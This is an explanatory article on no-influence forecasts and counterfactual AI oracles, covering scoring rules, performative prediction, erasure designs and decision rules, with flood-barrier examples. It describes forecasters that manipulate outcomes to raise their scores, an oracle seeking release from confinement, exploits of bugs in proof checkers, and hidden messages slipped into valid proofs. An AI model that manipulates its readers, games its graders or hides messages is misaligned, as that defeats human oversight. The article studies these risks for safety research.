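# Forecasts of a world in which nobody reads them, and how far decision makers can use them

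## What a no-influence forecast is

A no-influence forecast, or baseline forecast, is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. An ordinary forecast of next week's share price has to allow for the traders who will see it and trade on it. A no-influence forecast predicts what the price would be if nobody saw the forecast. The *unread world* is the course of events in which nobody sees the forecast, and the *read world* is the one in which people see it and respond.

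Most of the work on such forecasts comes from AI safety research, where the forecaster is an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. The underlying problem, that a public prediction can cause or prevent the event it predicts, is older than AI. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces it to a debate from the 1920s to the 1950s over whether it makes social events impossible to predict.

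A no-influence forecast describes a world in which nobody reads the forecast. The reason to ask for one is how forecasters, and forecasting machines in particular, are scored. The request can seem odd, because people who commission a forecast normally intend to read it, and a forecast that assumes they won't doesn't seem to answer their question.

### Grading a forecaster on what happens

Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to a yes-or-no event. Record the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared-error score is minus the square of the gap between p and the outcome, so a forecast of 0.7 scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the average score works out at

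−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster's report can't change it. The first term reaches its maximum, zero, when p = q. The forecaster therefore scores best by reporting its true belief. A grading method with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*, and it is strictly proper if every other report scores worse. The same score works for quantities such as prices, where the best report is the expected value.

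Developers now train forecasting models on scores of this kind. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a reward based on the Brier score, which is the squared-error score up to scaling. The questions had already resolved, so the model's answers could not affect the outcomes. The model in *Future-as-Label* (2026) receives a logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, after each event has resolved.

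With open questions and a public forecast, that protection disappears. Write g(p) for the probability of the event once people have responded to an announced forecast p, and call g the *reaction function*. The average score becomes

−(p − g(p))² − g(p)(1 − g(p)).

The second term now also depends on p, so a forecaster can raise its score by choosing an announcement that makes the event nearly certain or nearly impossible.

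Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the reaction function is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcing a 0.1 probability of a bank run makes the actual probability 0.1, and the same holds for 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts that are correct once announced are called *self-consistent*. A forecaster that announces 0.1 scores −0.09 on average. The highest average score, −0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain (p = 1). By the formula, that announcement makes the probability of a run 0.946, so the forecast with the best score is slightly wrong and very likely to ruin the bank.

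Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are reaction functions under which the best-scoring report misstates the forecaster's beliefs, even when exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. They also find that, under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring report is almost never honest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Prediction in which the forecast helps cause the outcome is called *performative prediction*.

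A forecast's influence can matter even if the forecaster aims only to be accurate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a forecaster has an incentive to steer the world towards predictable outcomes, which are not generally good ones. Dead people, for example, are easier to predict than living people. Hubinger and colleagues are less sure that a trained model would actually steer. A model that learns from historical text has never influenced its own training data, so its training gives it no incentive either to account for its influence or to ignore it.

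### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a remedy that keeps the scoring rule and changes when it applies. They deliberately assume the worst about the oracle: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of the answers open to it would eventually lead to its release from confinement. Their *counterfactual oracle* is a question-answering AI that earns a reward for accuracy only when its answer stays hidden from everyone. It works like this:

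1. The users ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. A random device, whose result the oracle cannot foresee or affect, decides whether an *erasure event* E occurs. The probability of E is small.
4. If E does not occur, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only afterwards do the users read o.
5. If E occurs, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores it, waits for the real value of F and rewards the oracle with a proper score S(F, o).

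In symbols the reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E equals 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise.

To find the best answer, start with the average reward. It equals the probability of E multiplied by the average score in the erased cases. The answer cannot change the probability of E, so that factor shrinks every possible reward by the same proportion and leaves their ranking alone. In the erased cases nobody has seen o, so F cannot depend on it, and the assumption that makes a scoring rule proper holds again. With the squared-error score, the average in those cases is

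−(o − m)² − v,

where m is the expected value of F given E and v is the variance of F given E. Only the first term depends on o, and it is largest at o = m. The best answer is therefore the expected outcome given erasure, which is the no-influence forecast. An answer crafted to talk the users into something earns nothing, because it can only work on people who read it, and whenever people read it the reward is zero.

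*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the procedure as a biased coin flip between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". The oracle can influence the world only in read mode, and has an incentive to do so only in reward mode. Its answers in read mode are still useful to the users because it answers without knowing which mode it is in. A post titled *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains in machine-learning terms that erasure means the current case has become a training case. If the learner cannot predict which cases those will be, good behaviour on the training cases has to carry over to the rest.

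The oracle learns only from erased cases, so it learns slowly when erasures are rare. However, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of fictional companies, and its error in the erased cases fell to zero.

The design also requires users to ask questions that an automatic system can grade, and to let the graded event take place. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to carry out the treatment in the erased cases too, or the answer gives no useful information. The grading system has to resist manipulation. After an erasure, users must not put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle can anticipate that they will, its best answer describes a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast, so it is no longer a no-influence forecast.

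*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) later showed that the reward is unnecessary. A system that only predicts the next observation in a sequence can do the same job if it receives a special message whenever erasure happens. The users then ask for its best prediction on the assumption that the message has arrived. Armstrong describes the result as what the observation would have been had nobody seen the prediction, and that definition contains no loop. Running the predictor with and without the assumption also gives an estimate of how much the forecast would change events.

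### Later versions of the idea

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew the counterfactual oracle as a "twin network", two linked copies of one causal diagram. One copy represents the actual world, and the other represents a world in which nobody reads the answer. Only the second copy feeds into the reward.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle for which the erasures are only imagined. The oracle learns a model of the real world, then works out the best answer for an imagined world in which people always see a blank screen. Users no longer lose answers they asked for, but learning is harder because the data contain no real blank screens. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have been as uninformative as a blank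 screen.

Hubinger and colleagues considered asking a language model to predict a world in which people had committed to ignoring its output if a random number generator produced a certain number, and the number came up. They were generally pessimistic about this approach, because the model might treat the result as a sign of possible tampering by a deceptive AI, and other predictive systems in that world might still be predicting the model's answer. They concluded that one would probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI systems, which would be much stranger than a world missing one forecast.

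More recent work still aims to remove the incentive but relies less on the unread world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, although it may predict those consequences when asked. Heitzig objects to the unread world because the premise that nobody reads the answer is plainly false once someone has read it. If the outcome depends on what that reader believes, the answer describes the wrong world. This objection challenges the usefulness of the answer but not the incentive argument, and how much it matters depends on what people do differently in the two worlds.

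### People still act in the unread world

People still act in a world where nobody reads the forecast. They watch the river, remember the last flood, follow standing plans and read other people's forecasts. In Holtman's version they see a blank screen, and the oracle's prediction includes whatever they do in response.

The *default action* is what the decision maker would do without reading the forecast. A no-influence forecast always assumes some default action, and is not meant to describe nature without human intervention. If a town puts up flood defences every autumn regardless of what any forecaster says, a no-influence forecast assumes those defences are in place.

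### A town, a river and a barrier

The rest of the discussion uses the example of a town that must decide whether to build a temporary flood barrier before the rainy season. Costs are in arbitrary units.

| | No barrier | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss from flooding (a flood costs 100) | 40 | 10 |
| Cost of the barrier | 0 | 10 |
| Total expected cost | 40 | 20 |

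Without a forecast the town builds nothing, so building nothing is its default action. The letter b stands for the no-influence forecast when it is a probability or a single number, and here b = 0.4. A counterfactual oracle would also forecast 0.4, because its reward depends only on cases in which the town has seen no forecast and has built no barrier.

The reaction function g depends on how the town interprets the forecast. Suppose the town takes an announced probability p to be the risk it runs if it builds nothing, and knows that a barrier would bring the risk to 0.1. Doing nothing then appears to cost 100p, while building costs 20 in total, so the town builds when p is above 0.2. So g(p) = 0.1 when p is above 0.2, and g(p) = 0.4 otherwise. The baseline b is the risk when the town hears no forecast, so it is not defined as the value of g at any p.

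A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if announcing it moves the outcome towards it, and *self-defeating* if announcing it moves the outcome away. The newspaper's forecast was self-fulfilling, because announcing that a bank run was certain helped to bring it about. The town's baseline of 0.4 is self-defeating. It is above the threshold of 0.2, so a town that hears it will build the barrier.

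## How acting on a forecast makes it wrong

Once the town has heard the forecast of 0.4 and built its barrier, the risk of a flood is only 0.1. The forecast was right about the unread world and is wrong about the read one. The size of the error is the gap

g(b) − b,

which is the probability once people have responded to the announced baseline, minus the baseline itself. For the town the gap is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. For quantities such as prices, g(b) stands for the expected value after the announcement. A gap of zero means that publishing the baseline leaves the probability, or the expected value, where it was.

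Philosophers have mostly asked whether publication turns a true prediction false or a false one true. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, mentions a weaker definition by the philosopher Kopec, which requires only that publication change the probability of the predicted event. A baseline forecast meets this definition if there is any gap between the event's probability with and without publication.

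### Where the gap comes from

The simplest cause is the reader's own action, as with the town's barrier. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the machine-learning literature, gives the example of US school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating and spend more on pupils whose chance is low, hoping to prove the forecast wrong. A reader's action can also make a bad outcome more likely, as when a bank predicts a high risk of default and charges the borrower more interest.

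A forecast can also turn out to be far off even if the person who asked for it does nothing, because other people may learn of it and act on it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that predicts a small side road will be the fastest route for drivers leaving a concert. So many of them take it that it jams. Harel discusses a well-known example from the 1960s in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers who believe the forecast plant something else, so the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little.

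These causes call for different remedies. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could deal with its own influence by forecasting default separately for each interest rate. That would not stop applicants from changing their payment habits to get a better rating, which the researchers consider the harder problem.

A forecast can also change an outcome through confidence or effort, without anyone making a new decision. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer and decide how much money to put in, but the answer also affects how hard everyone works, even if the business plan stays the same. The legal scholar Saul Levmore, in *Capital Markets and Oracles* (2026), counts the placebo effect as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since patients sometimes improve after taking a sugar pill they expect to help. Such effects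 are hard to rule out in advance, because a founder who promises not to change her plans after reading a forecast may still be discouraged by it.

The gap g(b) − b includes some effects that Harel's definition of a reaction to a prediction leaves out. Suppose a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period, and newspapers cover the prediction because the topic is fashionable. Their coverage adds to the number of reports, although no editor believed the prediction or acted on its content. Harel does not count this as a reaction because nobody formed a belief about whether the prediction was true, but the extra reports are still part of the gap.

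### Direction and horizon

The sign of the gap shows which way the announcement pushed the outcome. After a warning, a negative gap means the forecast was self-defeating, and a positive gap means it was self-fulfilling. The signs swap when the forecast is bad news about something people want. If the founder learns her chances are worse than she thought, loses heart and does worse still, the gap is negative but the forecast is self-fulfilling, because the outcome moved in the direction of the news.

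A self-fulfilling baseline is still wrong as a number, because a push in either direction moves the outcome off it.

The gap often grows with the horizon because people need time to respond. They have no time to build a barrier if a flood is forecast for tonight, but they have months if it is forecast for the next rainy season. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of a new route recommendation, but loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model treats them. Suppose a fifth of the investors who have not yet reacted to a profit forecast react each month. If the gap eventually reaches 10, it is 2 after one month and about 6.7 after five.

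The gap can also change sign over time. Levmore imagines a famous investor, like Warren Buffett, announcing that private equity (investment in companies not traded on a stock exchange) is overvalued. Other investors follow and prices fall, as predicted. The private equity firms now have less money, so they buy only the best companies they can find, and their rate of return rises. A forecast of poor returns would then be self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later. Levmore concedes that this would be hard to test with real data because so many other things affect returns.

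### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a gap of known size into their experiment with fictional companies, of which there were 26. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so company 1 made 25 and company 26 made nothing. If the forecast was public, investors and consumers reacted to it, and the profit became

0.7 × baseline + 0.6 × forecast.

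A company with a baseline of 6 and a public forecast of 6 made 7.8 (4.2 + 3.6). The network's error fell to zero only on answers that were hidden from people.

The profit formula shows how much error has to remain. Let p be the forecast and b the baseline. On a read answer, the profit exceeds the forecast by

(0.7b + 0.6p) − p = 0.7b − 0.4p.

Training on hidden answers brings p to b, which leaves an error of 0.3b when an answer is read. The average of b² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so if users ask about every company equally often, the mean squared error on read answers settles at 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. More training on hidden answers cannot reduce this error, because the network already predicts correctly what happens when its answer is hidden.

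Users can't fix the forecast by adding the gap to it, either. If they publish 7.8 instead of 6, the profit becomes 4.2 + 4.68 = 8.88, so the new forecast is also too low.

However, if users publish all 26 forecasts and the same formula applies to each, every company earns 1.3 times its baseline, so their ranking stays the same. An investor looking for the most profitable company would choose company 1 whether or not the forecasts were published. Publishing only one forecast can change the ranking. For example, a public forecast of 20 for company 6 raises its profit to 26, above the 25 that company 1 earns without a public forecast.

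Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if reading the answer does not change which answer is best. They recommend such questions for oracles whose answers people always read. They think the worst questions for those oracles are ones where predicting an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely.

### Accuracy and usefulness

A forecast can be useful even if acting on it makes it inaccurate. The town builds a barrier because the forecast puts the risk at 0.4. The barrier cuts the town's total expected cost from 40 to 20, but it also lowers the risk to 0.1, which makes the forecast wrong by 0.3.

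A neighbouring town has the same costs and can build the same barrier, but its risk is only 0.15 if it builds nothing. Doing nothing costs 15 on average and building costs 20, so the town builds nothing after hearing a forecast of 0.15. The forecast is perfectly accurate but saves nothing, because the town would have done the same without it.

Publishing a forecast can also reverse a ranking, as it does with the two towns. The town with the higher baseline risk ends up at 0.1, below its neighbour, which stays at 0.15.

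The gap measures accuracy in the world where people read the forecast. Usefulness is how much the forecast lowers readers' expected cost, compared with what they would have done without it. Trying to make a forecast more accurate can make it useless. Suppose the forecaster expects the first town to build its barrier, so he announces 0.1, the risk the town will face once the barrier is built. The town thinks 0.1 is its risk without a barrier and decides not to build. The forecast is then wrong, because the risk is still 0.4, and it hasn't helped the town, because the expected cost is still 40.

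The town also has to understand what the baseline refers to. If residents took 0.4 to be their risk no matter what they did, they would see no point in building anything.

### What a track record can show

People tend to judge forecasters by whether their forecasts came true, so a forecaster whose warning prevents the predicted outcome can seem unreliable. Levmore calls this the predictor's dilemma. For example, if a teacher warns a student that they are likely to fail an exam, and the student studies harder and passes, the next student has less reason to believe the teacher. Levmore credits the economist Alex Tabarrok with applying the idea to politicians, who may spend too little on precautions against the disasters they foresee.

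If the town stops trusting the forecasts after several dry years and no longer builds the barrier, its flood risk returns to 0.4. The forecaster's record then improves, but the town's expected cost doubles.

Levmore doubts that the dilemma always leads to too few precautions. The student may well be grateful to the teacher, and a politician who fails to prepare for a disaster is likely to lose office if it happens. The teacher can also protect their reputation by saying what will happen if the student studies and what will happen if the student doesn't.

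More fundamentally, the record of read forecasts can't show whether the baseline was right. Imagine many towns like the first one, and three forecasters who announce 0.25, 0.4 and 0.9. All three are above the threshold of 0.2, so a town that hears any of them builds a barrier and then floods with probability 0.1. The table gives the average squared-error scores, where closer to zero is better.

| Announced probability | Flood risk if read | Score if read | Flood risk if hidden | Score if hidden |
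|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.11 | 0.4 | −0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.18 | 0.4 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.73 | 0.4 | −0.49 |

Floods that happen after people read a forecast show how well barriers work, but they give no information about the risk without a barrier. Worse, anyone who scores the forecasters on those floods will prefer the one who understated the danger by announcing 0.25. The company experiment has a similar bias. On read answers, a network whose forecasts were all 10% too high would have a mean squared error of about 14.4, lower than the 19.1 of a network that gets every baseline right.

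Scoring forecasters on hidden answers ranks them correctly, because nobody builds a barrier in response to a forecast they haven't seen. Levmore, who does not discuss AI, similarly concludes that a prophet's skill can be tested only on predictions that people ignore or never hear, unless the predicted event is a natural one that would happen regardless. Holtman compares erasure events, which hide the answers, to exploration in machine learning, where a system occasionally takes an unusual action to gather data that its normal behaviour would never produce.

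Each hidden answer leaves a town without its warning and raises its expected cost by 20. If one answer in 100 is hidden, collecting 100 hidden answers takes about 10,000 forecasts and adds 2,000 to the towns' total expected cost. Those 100 cases would give an estimate of the baseline to within about 0.1 either way, which is precise enough to reject 0.25 but not to tell 0.4 from 0.35.

Harel proposes comparing a theory's predictions from before people believed them with its predictions from after they did, a test that does not require withholding any predictions. A theory is self-defeating if the earlier predictions were true, the later ones were false, and the way people acted on their belief was enough to make the later ones false. Harel prefers this test to asking what would have happened without the prediction, because nobody can ever check the answer.

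Random erasure partly answers that worry, because it shows what would have happened on average across many towns, though not in any particular one. The before-and-after comparison is easier but assumes that nothing else changed between the two periods. If an engineer dams the river upstream in that time, the drop in floods will look like a response to the forecasts.

Hiding forecasts at random doesn't help when there is only one case. Decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to go extinct soon. Governments and conservation groups acted, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the species off its endangered list. Harel considers this a clear example of a self-defeating prediction. Supporting that reading requires evidence that the conservation work succeeded, because we would also expect the species to survive if the scientists had been too pessimistic.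 Epidemic projections that do not come true raise the same difficulty.

### The "wrong world" objection

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out a design for a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals of its own. The paper suggested asking for probabilities as if the output had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. Such a forecast can be wrong once people read it. Heitzig objects that it "describes the wrong world", because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced. Heitzig prefers to give them a range of values that allows for their reactions.

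The objection is stronger against forecasts that also assume the forecaster doesn't exist. In a world without the AI, its chips, electricity and staff would be put to other uses, which would affect the rest of the economy. The erasure design avoids this problem because the oracle still exists in the erased cases and only its answer is missing.

The Scientist AI programme has since moved towards Heitzig's position. Bengio and colleagues now treat releasing a forecast as an action with its own effects. They ask that a released figure still be the system's best estimate once the system has accounted for those effects. For instance, a price forecast should match the price traders reach after seeing it.

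Holtman argues, on the other side, that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its answers to become self-negating prophecies. A town asks about floods so that it can prevent the damage, and it hopes that doing so will make the forecast wrong.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. The town controls the barrier and knows its effect, so it only needs to know the risk without one, which the baseline provides. A trader who wants to know next month's price after the whole market has read the forecast needs a figure that includes the market's response, which the baseline omits. The founder is closer to the trader than to the town, because her investors' reaction to the forecast may decide what happens to her company whatever she does, and the baseline leaves that reaction out.

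Forecasting a world in which people read the forecast is difficult because the forecaster also has to know how they will react. Harel calls a reaction "weak" if it is predictable and nobody is trying to prove the forecast wrong. The farmers who switch away from wheat are reacting weakly in this sense, and a forecaster can at least try to allow for their reaction.

A "strong" reaction to a forecast is one that nobody could have predicted, because it involves inventing something new. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a technology that can. The forecast was still right about a world in which nobody read it, and it gave the engineer a reason to start work.

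Harel calls a reaction "vicious" if people set out to make the forecast fail. For example, a government economist might control the price of wheat and forecast how much farmers will grow at that price. Farmers who want a higher price could grow less than the forecast, at some cost to themselves, to discredit the economist. They could make any published figure wrong in this way. Harel thinks such behaviour may help explain why shortages often follow price controls, but admits that it would be hard to verify because firms would conceal it.

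In all of these cases, a baseline forecast can still be correct about what would happen if nobody read it, because that outcome does not depend on how people react to the forecast. Not every baseline is predictable, however. As Harel points out, people also invent things without a forecast prompting them.

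## Decisions a no-influence forecast can support

Anyone deciding whether to act has two expected costs to compare. Suppose an event would cost L, acting costs C, and acting changes the probability of the event from b to a. Doing nothing costs bL on average, and acting costs C + aL. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

(b − a)L > C.

For the town, the barrier reduces the expected loss by (0.4 − 0.1) × 100 = 30, well above its cost of 10. A no-influence forecast gives b but not a, the risk that remains after acting. In five cases, decision makers can still choose well using b and some facts about costs and effects.

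| When b is enough | Rule |
|---|---|
| Acting changes what the event costs, but not its probability | Act when b > C/L |
| Acting removes a known amount d of the risk | Act when d > C/L, provided b is at least d |
| Acting removes a known share r of the risk | Act when b > C/(rL) |
| Help is scarce, and the benefit of help rises with b | Help those with the highest b |
| People can check the answer for themselves | Use the answer if it passes |

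The first four rules assume that the default is to do nothing, so b is the risk without the action. They also assume that the risk stays at b if people read the forecast and do nothing. The second assumption fails if, for example, a founder loses heart after reading a forecast.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two policymakers. One faces a drought and is considering a rain dance. They need to know whether rain dances cause rain, which they can't learn from a weather forecast. The other sees clouds and is considering taking an umbrella to work. For that decision, they need only the chance of rain, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

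The paper puts the difference into a derivative. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and π(X, Y) the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X).

The term ∂π/∂X is the direct effect of the action X on the payoff π. For an umbrella, this effect depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. An action can also affect the payoff by changing the outcome Y, and estimating that effect requires causal knowledge. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only the prediction, because an umbrella has no effect on rain (∂Y/∂X = 0). A rain dance is useful only if it causes rain, so ∂π/∂X = 0 and the decision depends on the causal question alone.

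If carrying an umbrella costs C and getting soaked means a loss of L, the umbrella is worth carrying when the forecast probability of rain, b, is greater than C/L. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% chance of rain, which justifies an umbrella for anyone whose ratio of cost to loss is below 10%. Forecasters have long used this rule to measure what a forecast is worth. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, traces it to work from 1952 and 1977, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies it to six-hour forecasts of extreme rain. Both papers report a score that is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a user who knows only how often the event happens. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, an umbrella costs 1 to carry and a soaking costs 10. Someone who knows only these figures would always carry the umbrella, at a cost of 1 a day. A perfect forecast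 would cut the average to 0.2, so a forecast that cuts it to 0.6 achieves half of the possible saving and scores 0.5.

When actions don't affect the outcome, a single probability can settle the choice among any number of them. Suppose b is the probability of rain, and walking unprotected costs 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Carrying a leaky umbrella costs 1, plus another 2 if it rains, and a taxi costs 2.5 whatever the weather. The expected costs are then 10b for walking unprotected, 1 + 2b for the umbrella, and 2.5 for the taxi. The best choice is to walk unprotected if b is below 0.125, to take the umbrella if b is between 0.125 and 0.75, and to take the taxi if b is higher.

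Few real decisions fit the umbrella case perfectly. The main example in *Prediction Policy Problems* is hip and knee replacement, which is painful and takes months to recover from, so it makes sense only for patients who live long enough to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, who had the operation in 2010. They trained a model on two thirds of the patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on the rest. About 4% of all the patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the test patients in the top tenth for predicted risk.

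The researchers then simulated giving those operations to other eligible patients with a typical risk. Across Medicare, this avoided 10,512 futile operations and freed $158 million a year for people more likely to benefit. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, between three and four for every futile operation avoided.

Kleinberg and colleagues took two steps to keep their surgery example close to the umbrella example. They left out deaths in the first month, because the surgery itself might have caused some of them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had the most to gain from surgery, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections didn't vary significantly with predicted risk. This evidence is only indirect, because these visits don't measure how much a patient would value a few months with less pain.

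Sometimes a no-influence forecast can support a decision if the forecaster predicts something the decision hardly affects. For example, a flood barrier changes the chance that a town floods, but it hardly changes how high the river rises. A forecast of the probability that the river will overflow its banks therefore stays correct after the town builds the barrier. To work out its flood risk, the town then only needs to know how often the barrier holds.

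### Removing a known amount or share of the risk

Suppose an action removes the same amount of risk, d, from every town. Then b − a = d, and acting is worthwhile when dL > C, whatever the baseline risk b. For example, clearing a blocked drain might cost 2 and lower the risk of a flood by 0.05, which would reduce the expected loss by 5. Clearing the drain is then worthwhile whether a town's flood risk is 0.4 or 0.15. The forecast does no harm here, but it helps only by showing that there is at least d of risk to remove.

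The forecast matters more when the action removes a known share of the risk, r. The risk falls from b to (1 − r)b, so acting saves brL and is worthwhile when

brL > C, or b > C/(rL).

A barrier that holds in three floods out of four has r = 0.75, whether the town floods often or rarely. It lowers the first town's chance of flooding from 0.4 to 0.1, and the threshold for building it is 10/(0.75 × 100), or about 0.133.

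That is lower than the 0.2 threshold the town has used for building so far, which assumed that a barrier leaves a risk of 0.1 wherever it is built. Both assumptions fit the first town, and so does the assumption that a barrier removes up to 0.3 of the risk. They give different results for the neighbouring town, where the baseline is 0.15 and doing nothing costs 15.

| What a barrier does | Neighbour's risk with a barrier | Neighbour's cost if it builds | Build when b is above |
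|---|---|---|---|
| Removes up to 0.3 of the risk | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Removes three quarters of the risk | 0.0375 | 13.75 | 0.133 |
| Leaves a risk of 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 |

The neighbour should build in the cases in the first two rows but not in the third. Neither a perfect forecast of 0.15 nor the first town's experience is enough to determine which case applies, so an engineer would have to find out how barriers fail.

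However, the decision maker doesn't always need an exact figure for r. With b = 0.4, the first town should build if r is above 10/(0.4 × 100) = 0.25. An error in r matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of that threshold, so an engineer who estimates r at 0.5 when it is really 0.75 still gives the town the right advice. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) makes the general point that choosing the best treatment for each person doesn't require accurate or unbiased estimates of its effect.

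### Ranking by risk

Often there isn't enough help for everyone, and decision makers have to choose who gets it. If the benefit, b − a, always rises with the baseline b, they can help those who would gain the most by choosing the people with the highest baselines, without knowing how large the benefit is. For instance, if help removes a constant share r of the risk, the benefit is rb, so a village with twice the baseline risk gains twice as much.

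Now suppose two villages compete for one barrier, and a flood would cost either of them 100.

| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a barrier | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Risk with the barrier | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Expected saving | 5 | 20 |

If the villages are ranked by baseline, the barrier goes to A, which may be so low-lying that the river usually flows over the barrier anyway. The villages' combined expected loss is then 85, compared with 70 if the barrier had gone to B. The forecasts were exactly right, but following them gave up three quarters of the possible saving.

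*Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2022) gives two conditions that together guarantee that ranking cases by baseline also ranks them by benefit. First, a single underlying factor must account for everything the available data reveal about both the baseline and the benefit. Second, the baseline and the benefit must rise and fall together as that factor changes. The rankings can also match when these conditions don't hold, and the factor doesn't have to be observed.

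A nudge, such as a reminder to exercise, makes an option slightly more attractive, so it changes the decision only of people who were already close to choosing that option. In one model, a nudge raises a 5% chance of the desired choice to about 8%, a 44% chance to 56%, and a 90% chance to about 94%. The effect is largest for people in the middle of the range, so ranking people by their baseline, meaning their chance of making the choice without the nudge, is not generally a good way to choose whom to nudge. It works in much of advertising, because even the likeliest customers rarely have more than a single-digit chance of buying, and in that range a higher baseline means a larger effect.

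A faulty ranking may also do little damage if the budget is large. When baselines in the model range from 0 to 60%, everyone with a baseline above 28% gains more than 11 percentage points. An organisation that can afford to nudge all of those people loses nothing by ranking them in the wrong order.

Field trials of targeting by predicted risk can show whether benefit rises with risk in practice. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin describe a dispute over places on training courses for unemployed people. One side would give the best places to people at the highest risk of long-term unemployment. The other would give them to people at moderate risk, because it expects that those at the highest risk won't benefit. In Swiss administrative data, however, training tended to help higher-risk workers more. If that holds elsewhere, ranking people by risk suits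 both those who want to prioritize the people at highest risk and those who want to prioritize the people who would benefit most.

### Answers that people can check

A forecast doesn't have to be a number. Someone can ask an oracle to predict the text of a proof, a design or a research paper that people would have produced if they had never seen its answer. A valid proof is valid in the read world and in the unread one, so the gap between the two worlds no longer matters. Let s be the chance that the answer passes a reliable check, v the value of an answer that passes, and k the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

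sv > k.

If a proof would be worth 100 and a check costs 1, even a 5% chance of success leaves an expected gain of 4.

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, in the post *Contest*. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* explains that the best entries for the counterfactual oracle got it to report what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. The winner, Wei Dai, suggested asking for the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. When its answer was erased unread, a program would reward the oracle for similarity to the real posts. Otherwise, researchers would read the predicted posts early and build on them. It wouldn't matter that the real posts then turned out differently, as long as the arguments in the predicted ones were good.

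Wei Dai also proposed a wider version, "Plagiarize the future", in which people ask the oracle for articles from any future newspaper or journal. Many of those articles would be hard to check. A predicted news report of an earthquake is an ordinary forecast, and acting on it raises the same questions as acting on any other. Wei Dai warned that the oracle would miss any disaster severe enough to destroy its grading system, so a lack of bad news could falsely reassure people.

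A proof is much easier to check than an essay. Giammona suggested asking for a proof of an important theorem in a format that a proof-checking program can read. In the erased cases, the oracle would score well if the program accepted the proof and badly if it didn't. This goes beyond predicting human work, because the oracle could find a proof that nobody would have written. Giammona worried that the oracle might exploit bugs in the program, and suggested using several different programs to make that harder.

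Checking that an answer is correct doesn't make it safe to read. Armstrong pointed out that anyone can hide a message in a correct proof by adding unnecessary steps. Other entrants suggested asking for the shortest proof, which leaves less room for a hidden message.

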